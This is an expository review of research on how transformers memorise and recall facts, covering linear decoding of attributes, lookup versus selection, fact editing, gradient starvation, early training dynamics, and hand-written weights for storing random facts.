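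A model might not use an attribute even if a linear map can read it. To test whether it does, the researchers used the same maps to calculate the smallest change to a subject's vector that would replace its attribute for one relation. The model's answer for that relation generally switched to the new attribute, and its answers for the other relations stayed the same. The scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers tried several versions of the intervention on each model and reported the best.

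Ravfogel and colleagues also tested whether a trained network could recall facts it had never seen. They froze the network, drew new random facts, and used the old maps to calculate subject embeddings that would encode them. Accuracy on the new facts was substantial without further training. It should have been at chance if the MLP had stored the original facts, so this is strong evidence that the MLP had learned to select. In the control, the same procedure gave accuracy near chance.

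The mistakes of models with too few dimensions also fit this account. At 48 dimensions, a model with 16 relations got 59% of the facts right, and 84% of its errors were attributes of the correct subject under a different relation. If wrong answers were random, only 0.4% would be of this kind. In a frozen-embedding model of similar accuracy, the share was 39%. The 48-dimensional model gave the correct attribute an average probability of 36%, and the subject's 15 other attributes a combined 34%. In ordinary language, a question about a birthplace also makes all place names more likely, which should help to rule out "physicist". The synthetic task lacks this cue because every relation draws on the same pool of attributes.

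### Evidence from pretrained models

The theory does not transfer directly to pretrained models, because most names consist of several tokens. "Eiffel Tower" has no row of its own in the embedding table, so the model has to assemble a vector for the tower in its early layers. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore looked for readable attributes at every layer of five pretrained models, the largest with about 14 billion parameters. They trained linear maps from the vector at the subject's last token to the output vector of the attribute's first token.

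At the best layer, the maps ranked the right token first in the whole vocabulary for 58 to 66% of facts about people and 33 to 46% of facts about films, again for subjects left out of the fitting. On T-REx, a benchmark of facts from Wikipedia, they reached 53 to 55%, compared with 14 to 18% for always giving the most common answer. Accuracy on T-REx peaked about three quarters of the way through the network, so facts become easier to read from the subject's vector as the layers add information to it.

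Unlike random facts, however, real facts are partly predictable, since a name often hints at a person's nationality or language. On T-REx, the maps identified about 85% of languages spoken but only 30 to 40% of places of birth, which suggests that some of their accuracy comes from such hints. The researchers also did not intervene on the pretrained models, so these results do not show that the models use the information.

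How well a linear map works also varies widely between relations. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, fitted one map per relation to OLMo-3-7B, an open language model. The map for capital cities gave the model's own answer for 87.5% of countries, while the map for fathers did so for 7.5% of people. To explain the difference, they estimated which words the model was likely to produce about each subject after the neutral phrase "is known for", without using the relation. The linear map tended to work better for relations where this estimate ranked the model's answers higher. The correlation across 28 relations was 0.74 in OLMo-3-7B and between 0.43 and 0.69 in six other models. The estimate was much worse at predicting which individual facts within a relation the map would get right.

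The researchers also split each linear map into a term that depends on the subject and a constant that is the same for all subjects. For 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city, the capital-city map gave the correct capital for 12. It still gave 12 correct capitals when the researchers replaced its subject term with the one from the largest-city map, but none when they used the constant alone. The subject term therefore seems to encode both cities, while the constant seems to favour one of them. This resembles selection, though the maps only crudely approximate the model, which answered all 22 correctly.

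Rohweder and colleagues argue that a pretrained model could use both lookup and selection. Early and middle layers could look up a subject's attributes and add them to its vector, and later computation could then select from that vector. Finding one mechanism would therefore not be evidence against the other.

### Relations that no training example states

In the task with random facts, the embeddings have nothing to encode beyond the facts in the training data. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) found embeddings that also reflect relations between entities that never appeared together (*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*).

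Researchers trained transformers to memorise a network in which many separate paths lead out from a central node. Some training examples stated which nodes were neighbours. Others gave the outermost node of a path and asked for the path's first node after the centre. The researchers trained the models on these questions for three quarters of the paths and tested them on the rest. On networks of up to 50,000 nodes, accuracy on the held-out questions was as high as 100%.

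If the model had stored only pairs of neighbours in a lookup table, it would have had to trace each path back one node at a time, for up to ten steps. Learning such a chain from its final answer alone should be extremely hard, because a partly correct chain scores no better than a wrong one. But nodes on the same path had similar embeddings, so the model could skip these steps and pick whichever first node was closest to the given end. Tests on Mamba, an architecture without attention, gave similar results.

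Noroozizadeh and colleagues describe the two kinds of storage with two formulas for the score of node v after node u, where u and v also stand for the nodes' embeddings:

lookup: score = uᵀWv

geometric storage: score = uᵀv

The lookup stores the pairs in the matrix W, so the embeddings can be arbitrary. Geometric storage has no W, so neighbours must have similar embeddings. If A is close to B and B is close to C, then A tends to be fairly close to C, even if no example mentions A and C together.

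It is unclear why a model that could use the lookup develops the geometry instead. Training on questions about whole paths does not explain it, since the same clusters appeared in models trained only on pairs of neighbours. Lack of space might explain it in a narrow network, where learned embeddings greatly reduce the embedding dimension needed to store the facts. But on small graphs, the same architectures could also fit the data as a lookup when the researchers froze the embeddings.

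The geometry is also no easier to find than a lookup. In wide models on small graphs, gradient descent formed a lookup in two steps and took about 100 to form the geometry. A gradual move towards more compact solutions during training is a weak explanation for graphs with about as many edges as nodes, because the lookup there is at most twice as complex as the geometry, measured either in bits or by the size of the weights.

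A partial answer comes from a simpler model with only embeddings and no matrix between them. Even with more dimensions than the network had nodes, its embeddings came to reflect the network's broadest structure, such as which nodes lie on the same path. Noroozizadeh and colleagues give a partial mathematical account of this tendency. But this model cannot store facts as a lookup, so it cannot show why deeper models store them in geometry instead. The researchers leave open the possibility that a subtler measure of simplicity might explain this. Their evidence comes from artificial networks of symbols and fairly small models, and they do not claim that it extends to natural language.

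### Changing one fact

Lookup and selection lead to different predictions about editing. If an MLP stores the facts, replacing it should change them, as happened when Garcia and colleagues swapped the MLP of a one-layer transformer. If the MLP only selects, new facts require new embeddings but the MLP can stay the same, as in the test with the frozen network. The two results are compatible because Garcia and colleagues had already put the facts in the MLP, while Ravfogel and colleagues let the embeddings learn them.

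The side effects of an edit should differ too. Adding an outer product to a weight matrix disturbs unrelated subjects whose vectors overlap with the edited subject's. Changing one subject's row in an embedding table leaves other subjects' rows unchanged, so the main risk is to that subject's other attributes. This advantage shrinks if the embeddings encode how entities relate to one another, because moving one entity then changes its relation to many others. Noroozizadeh and colleagues suggest that this interdependence may limit how well editing works.

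Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2024) reported damage of this kind in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*. They trained a small transformer on 2,048 entities arranged in three independent circular orders, with facts such as which entity is two places clockwise of another. The model's internal vectors came to form rings that matched these orders. The researchers then changed single facts with ROME, which edits the weights of an MLP layer. Accuracy on an order that the method was supposed to preserve fell by about 2 percentage points when the new answer was one place away from the true one, and by 67 points when it was two places away. The measured distortion of the internal vectors was also more than ten times as large in the second case.

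Some damage to the edited order is expected, because the new answer contradicts other facts about the same circle. But the other orders are independent of the edited one, so contradiction cannot explain the damage to them. Edits to the order of the months in Llama 3 8B had similar effects. The further the edits moved the answers, the more they distorted the ring formed by the months and the lower the model scored on a general reasoning benchmark.

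These results suggest that editing the MLP can disrupt a geometry shared by many facts. They do not show that every edit must do so, since ROME and the related method used on Llama both assume that the MLP stores facts as a lookup. Nishi and colleagues did not test direct edits to the embeddings.

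## Theory: which predictive features gradient descent learns first

A network with enough capacity to store a fact may still learn it slowly. Each training step corrects only the remaining prediction error, which may be small because other features have already reduced it.

The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct next token. The derivative of the loss with respect to the correct token's logit is −(1 − p), so gradient descent pushes that logit up with a strength of 1 − p. It pushes each wrong token's logit down with a strength equal to that token's probability.

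In the earlier example, "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of", suppose the phrase "in the country of" and the general frequency of "France" already give "France" a probability of 0.6. A feature for the fact then receives a signal of 0.4. If they give it a probability of only 0.01, the signal is 0.99.

How strongly the model stores the fact depends on how well the other features already predict "France". Suppose that those features stay fixed and training stops when "France" reaches a probability of 0.99. Adding x to the logit of "France" adds x to ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), where p is its probability. The fact therefore has to contribute 4.2 if the other features alone give "France" 0.6, and 9.2 if they give it 0.01. A fact that contributes only 4.2 raises the probability to just 0.40 in a sentence where the other features give "France" 0.01.

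General features cannot remove all of the training signal for a fact, however. Suppose that "France" is the right answer in a tenth of all sentences with "in the country of". A feature that responds only to this phrase stops changing on average once it gives "France" a probability of 0.1, because the upward pushes (0.9 in a tenth of the sentences) then cancel the downward ones (0.1 in the rest). The sentence about the Eiffel Tower still gives the fact a signal of 0.9. Other features greatly weaken this signal only when they nearly determine the answer for a particular subject, as when a surname makes someone's nationality almost certain.

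The formula is exact for the logits but only a rough guide to the weights behind them. Much of the gradient is lost as it passes back through the unembedding matrix, because the residual stream has far fewer dimensions than the vocabulary. *Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) found that the output layer suppresses 95 to 99% of the gradient's norm.

### Gradient starvation

Gradient starvation occurs when a network learns one feature quickly, leaving too little error for it to learn others. Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) introduced the term in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*. They analysed a network with one hidden layer that sorts examples into two classes. Every example of the first class contains a common feature, and a fraction λ of them also contains a rare one. Neither feature occurs in the second class, so either is enough to identify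 the first. But the rare feature always appears with the common one, so learning the common feature leaves less error from which to learn the rare one. Under mild conditions on the starting weights, the rare feature's contribution to the logit is at most λ times that of the common feature.

If training stops as soon as the network is 99.99% confident about every example of the first class, the common feature contributes 9.2. A rare feature found in a tenth of the examples then contributes at most 0.92, so an example containing only that feature gets a confidence of 72% at most. The theorem gives these upper limits:

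| Share of examples with the rare feature | Training stops at 99% | Training stops at 99.99% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91% | 99% |
| 20% | 71% | 86% |
| 10% | 61% | 72% |
| 1% | 51% | 52% |

Rarity alone would hamper learning much less. In a simple logistic model, a feature that receives a tenth as many updates but has no competitor would still reach a logit of about 6.9, or 99.9% confidence. Longer training raises the limit very slowly. For it to reach 99% in the 10% row, the remaining error on the common feature would have to fall to about one in 10²⁰.

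Tachet des Combes and colleagues also trained a standard deep network to tell cats from dogs after brightening every dog picture and darkening every cat picture. It classified the altered test images perfectly but got only 43.2% of the original ones right, which is worse than guessing.

A feature can receive little gradient through attention even while the prediction error is large. The gradient on a position's attention score is proportional to the attention weight it already has, so if a head puts nearly all its weight on punctuation, the score for a name elsewhere in the sentence gets almost no gradient. Zhao and Du (2026), in *Syntax vs. Semantics*, proposed this mechanism and tested it on small transformers trained on synthetic code, where symbols such as "=" and ";" compete with variable names for attention. When they blocked the gradients from the symbols, the model learned to track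 variables sooner. Removing the symbols from the data had a similar effect, as did removing common function words in a natural-language task. A transformer also needs attention to move information about a fact's subject to the position where it predicts the answer, so the same mechanism could delay the learning of facts, but Zhao and Du did not test this.

### Simple features and frequent features

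Simplicity bias is the tendency of gradient descent to learn simple features before complex ones, and sometimes instead of them. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) recounts a well-known experiment in which Shah and colleagues trained networks on joined pairs of images. One class combined a handwritten 0 with a car, and the other a handwritten 1 with a truck. The networks relied entirely on the digit, so changing the vehicle did not affect their predictions. Larger networks and various kinds of regularisation did not change this. However, the 2026 paper found that the vehicle does register in the top-ranked components of such networks, which shows that a feature can register in a network without influencing its output.

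Gangavarapu, Li and colleagues (2026) extend the idea to language-model data in *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization*. They point out that a model can often predict the same text from a memorised phrase, a grammatical template or the topic, and that the loss drops as soon as the model has learned the easiest of these. Their mathematical analysis uses attention without the softmax on a regression task, where each feature is a direction in which the data vary. Early in learning, the weight v for a feature of strength λ grows at a rate proportional to λ²v². From the same small starting weight, a feature twice as strong therefore takes about a quarter of the time to learn.

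Gangavarapu and colleagues then looked for hard examples in a collection of 262,000 mathematics problems. They briefly trained a small model and selected the 38% of problems whose loss stayed high. Repeating those problems when fine-tuning four larger models improved accuracy by up to 18% in relative terms. Repeating the same number of random problems made little difference, and repeating easy ones lowered accuracy. The hard problems evidently needed more training, but we cannot tell from accuracy alone which features the models learned from them.

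In ordinary text, it is hard to separate simple features from frequent ones, since a feature such as a common word pair is both. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing for more research on training dynamics, raises the possibility that gradient descent is really biased towards patterns that occur disproportionately often, and that these happen to have simple statistics. The distinction matters for memorised facts because a fact about a famous subject appears more often than one about an obscure subject, but is no easier to derive from a rule.

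The order of learning also depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. Under plain gradient descent, deep linear networks learn one direction of the data at a time, and linear attention trains one head at a time. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) shows that a simplified version of Muon, a newer optimiser, removes both patterns. Results about plain gradient descent may therefore not apply to language models, which developers usually train with other optimisers.

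Muon's advantage on rare patterns can disappear, however. *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) trained small networks on a task in which one pattern made up 10% of the examples. Muon reached 67.6% accuracy on that pattern, compared with 55.6% for gradient descent with momentum. Freezing the first-layer weights attached to irrelevant background inputs raised both optimisers to about 85%. Fitting irrelevant details had apparently interfered with learning the rare pattern.

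### When a feature is worth its cost

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain the preference for simple features by the amount of information needed to describe the data. A model that uses a given feature has a total cost of

bits to describe the model + N × (excess bits per example)

where N is the number of training examples. The excess is what the model wastes by predicting less well than is possible. Suppose that a simple feature takes 100 bits to describe and wastes 0.5 bits per example, while a complex one takes 1,000 bits and wastes 0.1. The complex feature costs 900 bits more but saves 0.4 bits per example, so it becomes the cheaper choice beyond 2,250 examples.

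The same arithmetic applies to a fact. If storing it takes 10 bits and other features already give the right word a probability of 0.6, the fact saves log₂(1 ÷ 0.6), or 0.74 bits, each time it comes up. The total saving exceeds the 10 bits after 14 occurrences. If the other features give the word a probability of only 0.01, the fact saves 6.6 bits each time, and two occurrences are enough. As in the 1 − p rule, good alternative features delay the learning of a fact, but here the delay also depends on how many bits the fact takes to store.

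Marty and colleagues tested the theory on images of digits with two additional clues to the label, a colour and a small watermark. They estimated how much data a network needs to learn each feature, and used this to calculate the dataset sizes at which the preferred feature should change. Across their configurations, the predicted sizes had a correlation of 0.976 with the sizes at which trained networks switched. The networks switched gradually, whereas the theory predicts a sudden change. The theory concerns the amount of data rather than the number of training steps, so it does not directly predict the order of learning within one run.

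### The first steps of training a transformer

Predictive features don't compete at the start of training, because an untrained model gives every token about the same probability, so every correct token receives a signal close to 1. What a transformer learns first then depends on how often each pattern occurs and how many weight matrices the pattern needs.

In *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, Im, Oh and colleagues (2026) worked out which predictive features gradient descent learns first from ordinary text. Their transformer has attention layers but no MLP layers, and each token has its own coordinate, so the tokens do not start in superposition. All weights start at or near zero, and each gradient step uses the whole dataset.

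In the first step, the error at each position is the actual next token minus a uniform guess. The update to the output matrix (this model's unembedding) sums these errors for each current token, which gives a table of bigram statistics. The value matrices, which determine what attention copies, do not change in this step because their gradient is multiplied by the output matrix, which is still zero. From the second step on, they grow in proportion to η², where η is the learning rate. The gradient for the attention weights is multiplied by both the output matrix (of order η) and a value matrix (of order η²). The update multiplies this gradient by the learning rate, so the attention weights are of order η⁴.

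After s steps, each set of weights is approximately a fixed matrix of text statistics multiplied by one of these factors:

| Weights | Factor after s steps | Value for η = 0.005 and s = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Output | sη | 0.025 |
| Value | ½s(s − 1)η² | 0.00025 |
| Attention | (3C(s,4) + 2C(s,3))η⁴ | 0.00000002 |

Here C(s,k) is the number of ways to choose k steps out of s. The factors are the same for every layer.

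Three mappings make up the matrices of text statistics. The bigram mapping gives each pair of a current token i and a next token j the value

P(i) × P(j after i) − P(i) ÷ vocabulary size

Because of the factor P(i), the associations of a token that is ten times rarer grow ten times more slowly. A rare subject is therefore at a disadvantage even before it competes with other features.

The interchangeability mapping connects tokens that tend to follow the same words, such as "he" and "she", and gives more weight to frequent tokens. The context mapping connects a token to words that appear anywhere before it. In TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, it links "fish" to "pond" and "lake".

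The output matrix contains the bigram mapping, and each value matrix combines the context and bigram mappings. Together they make attention to "pond" raise the logits of "fish" and of words interchangeable with it. The attention weights come to favour earlier tokens that help predict the next one this way. By the same logic, "Eiffel" should raise the logits of "Paris" and "France" because both often appear after it, whichever relation the sentence is about. The model would then first learn to associate a subject with its attributes through co-occurrence, without distinguishing the relations between them.

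### Checks on trained models

Im and colleagues trained a three-layer model of this kind on TinyStories, with a vocabulary of 3,000 words and sequences of length 200. At a learning rate of 0.005, their theorem covers only the first five steps, but they trained for 100 epochs, or about 3,200 steps. The cosine similarity between the weights and the predictions, which is 1 when two matrices point in the same direction, never fell below 0.998.

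A model trained with a small learning rate has not moved far from its starting point, so the run at ten times that rate is a harder test. In that run, the cosine similarity was still at least 0.9 after 30 epochs and above 0.7 after 100. By epoch 100 the loss had dropped from 8.00, the value for a uniform guess, to 5.35. The model was still a poor predictor, but it had trained well beyond the range the proof covers. Cosine similarity ignores the size of the weights, so these figures confirm what the matrices contain but not how fast they grow.

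The researchers then removed the predicted component from one matrix at a time in the second model. Removing it from the output matrix raised the loss to 8.29, worse than a uniform guess. Removing it from a value matrix raised the loss to between 6.19 and 6.53, while removing it from an attention matrix left the loss at 5.36 or lower. This order matches the order of the factors in the theory.

Im and colleagues tested the theory on checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B, a practical language model with MLP layers and many attention heads. Its matrices differ in shape from those in the theory, so the researchers compared token similarities in the model with those the theory predicts, using 100,000 text samples from the web. Early in training, the two agreed strongly in every layer for the token representations, and in every layer except the first for attention. The paper shows these results as heat maps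 without stating the values. The agreement later faded, beginning with the earlier layers. Leaving out each layer's MLP output changed little except in the first layer, which suggests that early MLP layers learn much the same associations as the value matrices.

### A common word against the right answer

Bigram statistics can favour a different word from the one that completes a fact. After "Madrid is located in", "the" is a good guess based on "in" alone, and it competes with "Spain". Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024), in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, studied this kind of conflict in a synthetic task two years before the work of Im and colleagues.

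Each sequence in the task contains a trigger character several times, including at the end. Half the time, the trigger is followed by an answer character, which is chosen separately for each sequence. The rest of the time, it is followed by a "noise" token, which is the same in all sequences. The model can predict the noise token just by recognising the trigger, but to predict the answer it has to look back at what followed the trigger earlier.

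A two-layer transformer learned to predict the noise token within very few steps and the answer later. Once trained, it gave the noise token a probability of about 0.5, which is correct for this data. Removing the second feed-forward layer raised the answer's probability to about 0.98. That layer had stored the association with the noise token, while attention had learned to focus on earlier copies of the answer and avoid earlier noise tokens.

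Chen and colleagues proved a reason for this order in a simpler model, with one attention layer and one linear feed-forward layer side by side. All weights start at zero, the token vectors do not overlap, and training takes one step. The feed-forward layer receives only the last position, where the trigger always stands, so every example updates the same association. Attention, being untrained, averages over the whole sequence, which dilutes the signal. If the noise token follows the trigger with probability α and there are N ordinary tokens, the step raises the noise token's logit above the others by about

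feed-forward layer: η × α

attention layer: η × α ÷ N

With α = 0.5 and 65 characters, as in the experiment, these are 0.5η and 0.008η. The attention layer also needs on the order of N examples before its signal stands out from sampling error, while the number the feed-forward layer needs hardly depends on N.

A second theorem covers one gradient step on the attention weights after the feed-forward layer has learned the noise token, assuming unlimited data. Attention then begins to favour positions directly after the trigger, and among those it favours the answer over the noise token. This makes sense because the feed-forward layer already predicts the noise token at the right average rate, so attending to that token would do little to reduce the remaining error.

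### Truncating the feed-forward weights

To look for the same division in pretrained models, Chen and colleagues used LASER, a method that Sharma and colleagues introduced in 2023. LASER writes a weight matrix as a sum of outer products, keeps the largest and deletes the rest. After "Madrid is located in", the full Pythia-1B model gave "the" a probability of 0.499 and "Spain" 0.079. With truncated MLP weights, it gave "the" 0.027 and "Spain" 0.300.

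The full model could already give the answer, since it predicted "Spain" when the prompt ended with "in the country of". Truncation therefore removed a competing prediction rather than adding knowledge. Chen and colleagues classify this example as in-context reasoning because it combines a subject with a relation, but Madrid's country is also a memorised fact, which an MLP could store. The result suggests that predicting "the" depends on small components of the MLP weights that predicting "Spain" does not require, but it does not show that attention stores the fact.

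Truncation does not always improve accuracy either. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it raised the accuracy of Microsoft's Phi-3 model from 56.0 to 66.1% when the prompt contained one worked example. With the standard eight examples, it lowered Phi-3's accuracy from 82.7 to 82.3% and Llama 3.1 8B's from 56.0 to 53.8%.

Later work brings the theory closer to real models. *How Transformers Learn In-Context Recall Tasks?* (2025) analyses a feed-forward layer that also receives the output of attention, as in Chen and colleagues' experiments, and examines whether the model can handle answers it never saw in training. Im and colleagues replaced the synthetic task with ordinary text and let all the layers learn at once, but had to leave out the feed-forward layers.

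### From the first steps to the end of training

The theorems by Im and colleagues and the first two by Chen and colleagues cover only the beginning of training. A feature that a model learns first need not dominate at the end of training, and the results of the few proofs that cover the end differ by setting.

Chen and colleagues proved one such result for a single matrix that stores both the answers and the noise token, in a case with just two possible answers. As training continues indefinitely, the full matrix still gives the noise token its correct probability, but keeping only the largest outer product makes the probability of the right answer approach 1. The matrix therefore still stores the common association, but in a weaker component that truncation can remove.

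Nichani and colleagues followed factual recall throughout training in a transformer with linear attention and orthogonal token vectors. At first, only the weights that respond to the relation grow, and the model predicts the answer without using the subject. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) describes a plateau comparable to this stage in models trained on synthetic biographies. The loss in the linear-attention model later becomes arbitrarily small, so the model must have learned the facts as well. Learning the general feature first does not prevent the model from learning the facts here, because the relation alone cannot determine the answer.

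*Gradient Starvation* (2020) proves that when two overlapping features can each predict the answer, making the stronger one stronger reduces the network's final response to the weaker one. The result holds where training settles under cross-entropy loss with a penalty on large weights. More training cannot undo the effect, because the remaining error is too small to outweigh the penalty. Penalising large logits instead of large weights removes the coupling between the two features. The proof assumes two classes and a network so wide that its output is nearly a linear function of its weights.

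These results suggest that a language model should eventually learn a fact that its other features do not determine, given enough capacity and training. If those features almost determine the fact, the model's memory of it could stay weak permanently. Nobody has proved either claim for a full transformer trained on natural text.

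## Experiments on small networks that memorise random facts

Researchers can test these theories more directly with small trained networks than with proofs, because they can choose every fact, count how many the network has learned and inspect all of its weights.

Most of these experiments use facts with random answers. There is no pattern to learn, so a network that answers reliably must have memorised the facts. Random answers also make it easy to calculate how much a network has stored. Choosing one of 64 equally likely labels takes 6 bits, so 1,000 such facts contain 6,000 bits. Real facts rarely allow this calculation, because they are partly predictable.

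### Which parts of a transformer help

In 2026, interpretability researchers set a challenge to write down, without training, weights that memorise as many random facts as a trained network can. Each fact consists of two input tokens and a label. The same token can occur in many facts, so the network has to use both tokens to find the label.

The researchers first tested which parts of a one-layer transformer matter for this task. They made every part optional, including attention, the MLP, normalisation, biases and the residual connection around the MLP, and trained all the variants. For each variant, they searched for the largest number of facts that at least one of 11 networks with different starting weights could learn perfectly.

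Adding the MLP made the largest difference, raising the number of facts learned by 60 to 373%, depending on the other settings. The true benefit at the low end is probably larger, because the dataset contained only 1,024 facts and the best networks learned all of them.

Attention mattered much less. The researchers compared learned attention with two simpler ways of combining the tokens. One used attention with fixed, equal weights, and the other used no attention and added two embeddings, taken from a separate table for each position. Without an MLP or normalisation, all three methods reached about 208 facts. In almost every other setting, adding the embeddings worked best and learned attention worst. Learned attention could have reproduced the fixed weights exactly, so it must have done worse because it is harder to train.

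Attention therefore seems to do little in this task beyond adding the two tokens' vectors, leaving the lookup to the MLP. But the task also requires little of attention, because the input contains only the two relevant tokens. In the tasks used by Nichani and colleagues and by Vural and colleagues, attention had to find the relevant tokens among irrelevant ones.

Networks with normalisation and an MLP of ReLU neurons, but no biases and no residual connection around the MLP, unexpectedly learned almost as few facts as networks without an MLP. A reader of the challenge showed that lack of capacity was not the cause. He took the weights of a network without normalisation that had learned 672 facts and copied them into the problematic architecture, which had never learned more than 504 in training. With the copied weights, the network got all 672 right. This had to work because normalisation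 here only multiplies each vector by a positive number, which does not change the ranking of the labels.

Training probably fails on some facts because all the neurons can become inactive for a fact, and the ReLU then blocks the gradient needed to correct it. Adding a bias to the MLP's output let the network learn all 1,024 facts, but this explanation does not account for why removing normalisation also helps. These experiments measure how many facts the network learns through gradient descent, which can be well below the number it could store.

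### Writing the weights by hand

The challenge allows formulas and step-by-step procedures for setting the weights but forbids gradient descent and other general-purpose optimisers. These rules are meant to produce an explanation of how the weights store the facts, which an optimiser does not give because it only finds weights that work.

The challenge uses a simplified network with fewer neurons than input tokens. Each token has one weight per neuron for each of the two input positions. Each neuron adds its weights for the two tokens and applies a ReLU, and a readout matrix converts the activations into a score for each label.

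The researchers' own solution assigns each label a different set of neurons, and these sets overlap. When the network receives a fact, every neuron in the correct label's set must be inactive, while as many other neurons as possible should be active. The readout computes each label's score with negative weights on the neurons in its set and zero weights on the rest. The correct label therefore scores exactly 0, and a wrong label scores below 0 unless all its neurons are also inactive.

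The correct label's neurons are inactive, so they all output exactly 0. If they were active instead, their outputs would differ in strength, and a wrong label with a few strongly active neurons could outscore the right one.

To set a neuron's input weights, the procedure lists all the facts for which the neuron must be inactive. It gives the most frequent tokens in that list a weight of −1. If a fact on the list contains none of these tokens, both of its tokens get 0. All remaining tokens get 1. Suppose that a neuron must be inactive for the pairs A–P, A–Q and B–R, and that the procedure counts only A as frequent. Then A gets −1, B and R get 0, and every other token gets 1:

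| Pair | Sum of weights | Activation | Must be inactive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–P | −1 + 1 = 0 | 0 | Yes |
| A–Q | −1 + 1 = 0 | 0 | Yes |
| B–R | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 | Yes |
| B–P | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 | No |
| C–S | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 | No |
| A–S | −1 + 1 = 0 | 0 | No |

The last row shows a drawback of this method. The neuron is unnecessarily inactive for A–S, so it does not help rule out wrong labels for that pair.

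Larger sets make an accidental match less likely. If each neuron were active for half of all facts, independently of the others, all the neurons in a wrong label's set would be inactive one time in 8 for a set of three, and about one time in 1,000 for a set of ten. But with larger sets, each neuron belongs to more labels and has to be inactive for more facts, so the researchers tried a range of sizes and kept the best.

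### The gap between written and trained weights

At a required accuracy of 90%, the trained networks stored about 9.7 times as many facts as the hand-written ones. Capacity grew at nearly the same rate in both, as the model dimension to the power 1.93 for hand-written networks and 1.97 for trained ones. When perfect accuracy was required, the gap widened as the networks grew, and it was about 27-fold at one size.

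Keeping the hand-written input weights and training only the readout reduced the shortfall at 90% accuracy to a factor of 3.5. The hand-written readout therefore accounts for a factor of about 2.8, and the input weights for the rest. The hand-written input weights are still useful, since random input weights with a trained readout did considerably worse.

Other constructions also performed worse than trained networks, including the closed-form MLPs of Garcia and colleagues. *Progress report on a Toy Model Of Memorization* (2025) describes a network that learned a random table of bits at about 2 bits per parameter, while the best hand construction reached 1.58. The challenge's designers adapted the construction by Dugan and colleagues to their task. In preliminary tests, it outperformed their hand-written network and the hybrid, but was well behind the trained network.

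These gaps suggest that researchers understood how capacity grows with size better than how training fits so many facts into a network. Within days of the challenge's publication, however, AI agents found hand-coded solutions that performed about as well as the trained networks, and sometimes slightly better. The researchers then asked the agents for solutions whose weights and neuron activity also resemble those of trained networks.

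A network can store facts efficiently in a way that training would probably never find. With one more neuron than there are input tokens, a simple construction can store a label for every possible pair of tokens. The extra neuron is always active, and each of the others belongs to one token. The first token in a pair switches off all of these others except its own, and the second token sets that neuron's activation to a number that stands for the label. The extra neuron lets the readout pick the label with the nearest number. If the activation is 4, the readout gives label number c a score of 2 × 4 × c − c², so labels 3, 4 and 5 score 15, 16 and 15. Only two neurons are active for any fact, which is very different from what the researchers saw in trained networks.

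The main hand-written solution differs from trained networks. It identifies labels by which neurons are inactive, while trained networks seem to use patterns of active neurons. Its input weights take only three values, whereas the input weights of trained networks cluster loosely around three values when there are few facts to learn and spread out when the network holds as many facts as it can.

Efficient storage may also make it hard to say which weights hold a particular fact. For bilinear layers, which multiply two linear functions of the input instead of applying a ReLU, another researcher found a closed-form solution in which the way each fact is stored depends on the others, so adding one means adjusting all the rest. If trained language models store facts this way, we may not be able to delete a single fact by removing part of the weights.

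### When embeddings take over the storage

The challenge suggests that the MLP is the main store of facts, but this depends on the task. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) trained one-layer transformers to recall a random object for every combination of a subject and a relation. Each entity had its own token with a learned embedding. For each number of facts, they searched for the smallest dimension at which the model could memorise them all.

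A model with only 19 dimensions learned 49,920 facts. The smallest sufficient dimension grew with the logarithm of the number of facts, much as Ravfogel and colleagues found with learned embeddings. The embedding table again offsets most of the reduction in parameters, and in the largest experiment it held 99% of them. Including the table, models that learned at least 1,560 facts stored between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per parameter.

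In another experiment, Basareh and colleagues kept the number of facts at 9,216 but changed the number of entities. The model needed 6 dimensions with 9,216 entities and one relation, but 45 with 96 entities and 96 relations. In the 45-dimensional model, the embedding table had only 192 rows, and about three quarters of the parameters were outside it. By the same count of bits, this model still stored about 1.8 bits per parameter. This suggests that gradient descent can store facts in either the embeddings or the other weights, depending on where the parameters are, although the researchers did not examine the models' internals to check.

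### Two ways to recognise a name

Counting the facts a network has memorised does not show what algorithm it has learned. To study the algorithm, other researchers used a task small enough to understand completely. A network receives a first name and a last name and has to decide whether they belong to the same famous athlete. The list has eight athletes, including Babe Ruth, Peyton Manning and Michael Jordan.

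The researchers first wrote a network with six neurons by hand. Its design amounts to giving each athlete a three-digit binary code, with one neuron for each possible value of each digit. A neuron computes

ReLU(first name + last name − 1)

where each name counts as 1 if its owner's code has the neuron's digit, and as 0 otherwise. The neuron is therefore active only if both names fit. "Peyton Manning" activates three neurons, one for each digit. The codes of Peyton Manning and Babe Ruth agree in two digits, so "Peyton Ruth" activates only two neurons, and a threshold of 2.5 rejects it. "Babe Jordan" activates none.

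Each neuron helps to recognise four athletes, so the network stores the names in superposition. It needs only twice as many neurons as binary digits, so 12 neurons are enough for 64 athletes.

When the researchers trained a network with six neurons on the same task, it used this mechanism only in part. A couple of neurons added evidence for valid names, as in the hand-written network. Others worked in pairs to detect invalid ones. In effect, these pairs give each first name a number and the matching last name its negative:

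| Input | Sum | ReLU(sum) | ReLU(−sum) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Babe Ruth | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 | 0 | Valid |
| Peyton Manning | 2 − 2 = 0 | 0 | 0 | Valid |
| Peyton Ruth | 2 − 1 = 1 | 1 | 0 | Invalid |
| Babe Manning | 1 − 2 = −1 | 0 | 1 | Invalid |

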